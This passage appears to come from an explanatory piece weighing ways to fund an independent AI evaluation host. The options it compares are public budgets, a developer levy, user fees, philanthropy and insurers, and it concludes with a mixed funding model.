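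Public funding makes sense for a service that protects people who never buy the product. It also lets a host keep working after it embarrasses a company. Britain's funding plan runs to 2029/30, and knowing its budget several years ahead helps the institute recruit engineers and build secure rooms. But a later government can change the plan, and the officials who set the budget may also be trying to attract investment from the same companies.

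Under a levy, developers pay, but none can withdraw its share after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing. For example, if the companies covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.02% levy would raise $20 million. That would pay for the chips in the four-developer example and leave more than $15 million for people and security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. However, a levy requires legislation, and a flat share of revenue would not account for the host's higher costs for a company with many unusual models.

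User fees discourage waste. An evaluator who pays by the hour has a reason to test her code on a small model first, and the host learns which services people value. Even a university group could afford $2.29 an experiment. But fees high enough to cover idle time and security would exclude the evaluators with the least money, who are often also the least dependent on developers. To avoid this, the host could charge only for jobs that take the whole machine, such as full fine-tuning.

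Donors can move quickly and support work that no government or company wants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Manifund, a funding platform, supported members of the team at NDIF. But donors may have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Philanthropy is also poorly suited to funding a machine that has to run every day for years.

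Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But insurers have a reason to pay only if they cover AI risks, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude those risks from their policies.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any single funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. A mixture would suit the different kinds of cost. Chips, security and permanent staff cost much the same whether the host is busy or idle, so a levy or a public budget could cover them. Only the developer's engineers know its serving stack, so the developer would have to provide their time whoever paid the other bills. A contract could specify how many days of help the developer owes for each new model and how quickly it must answer, and penalise it if late help makes the host miss its window.
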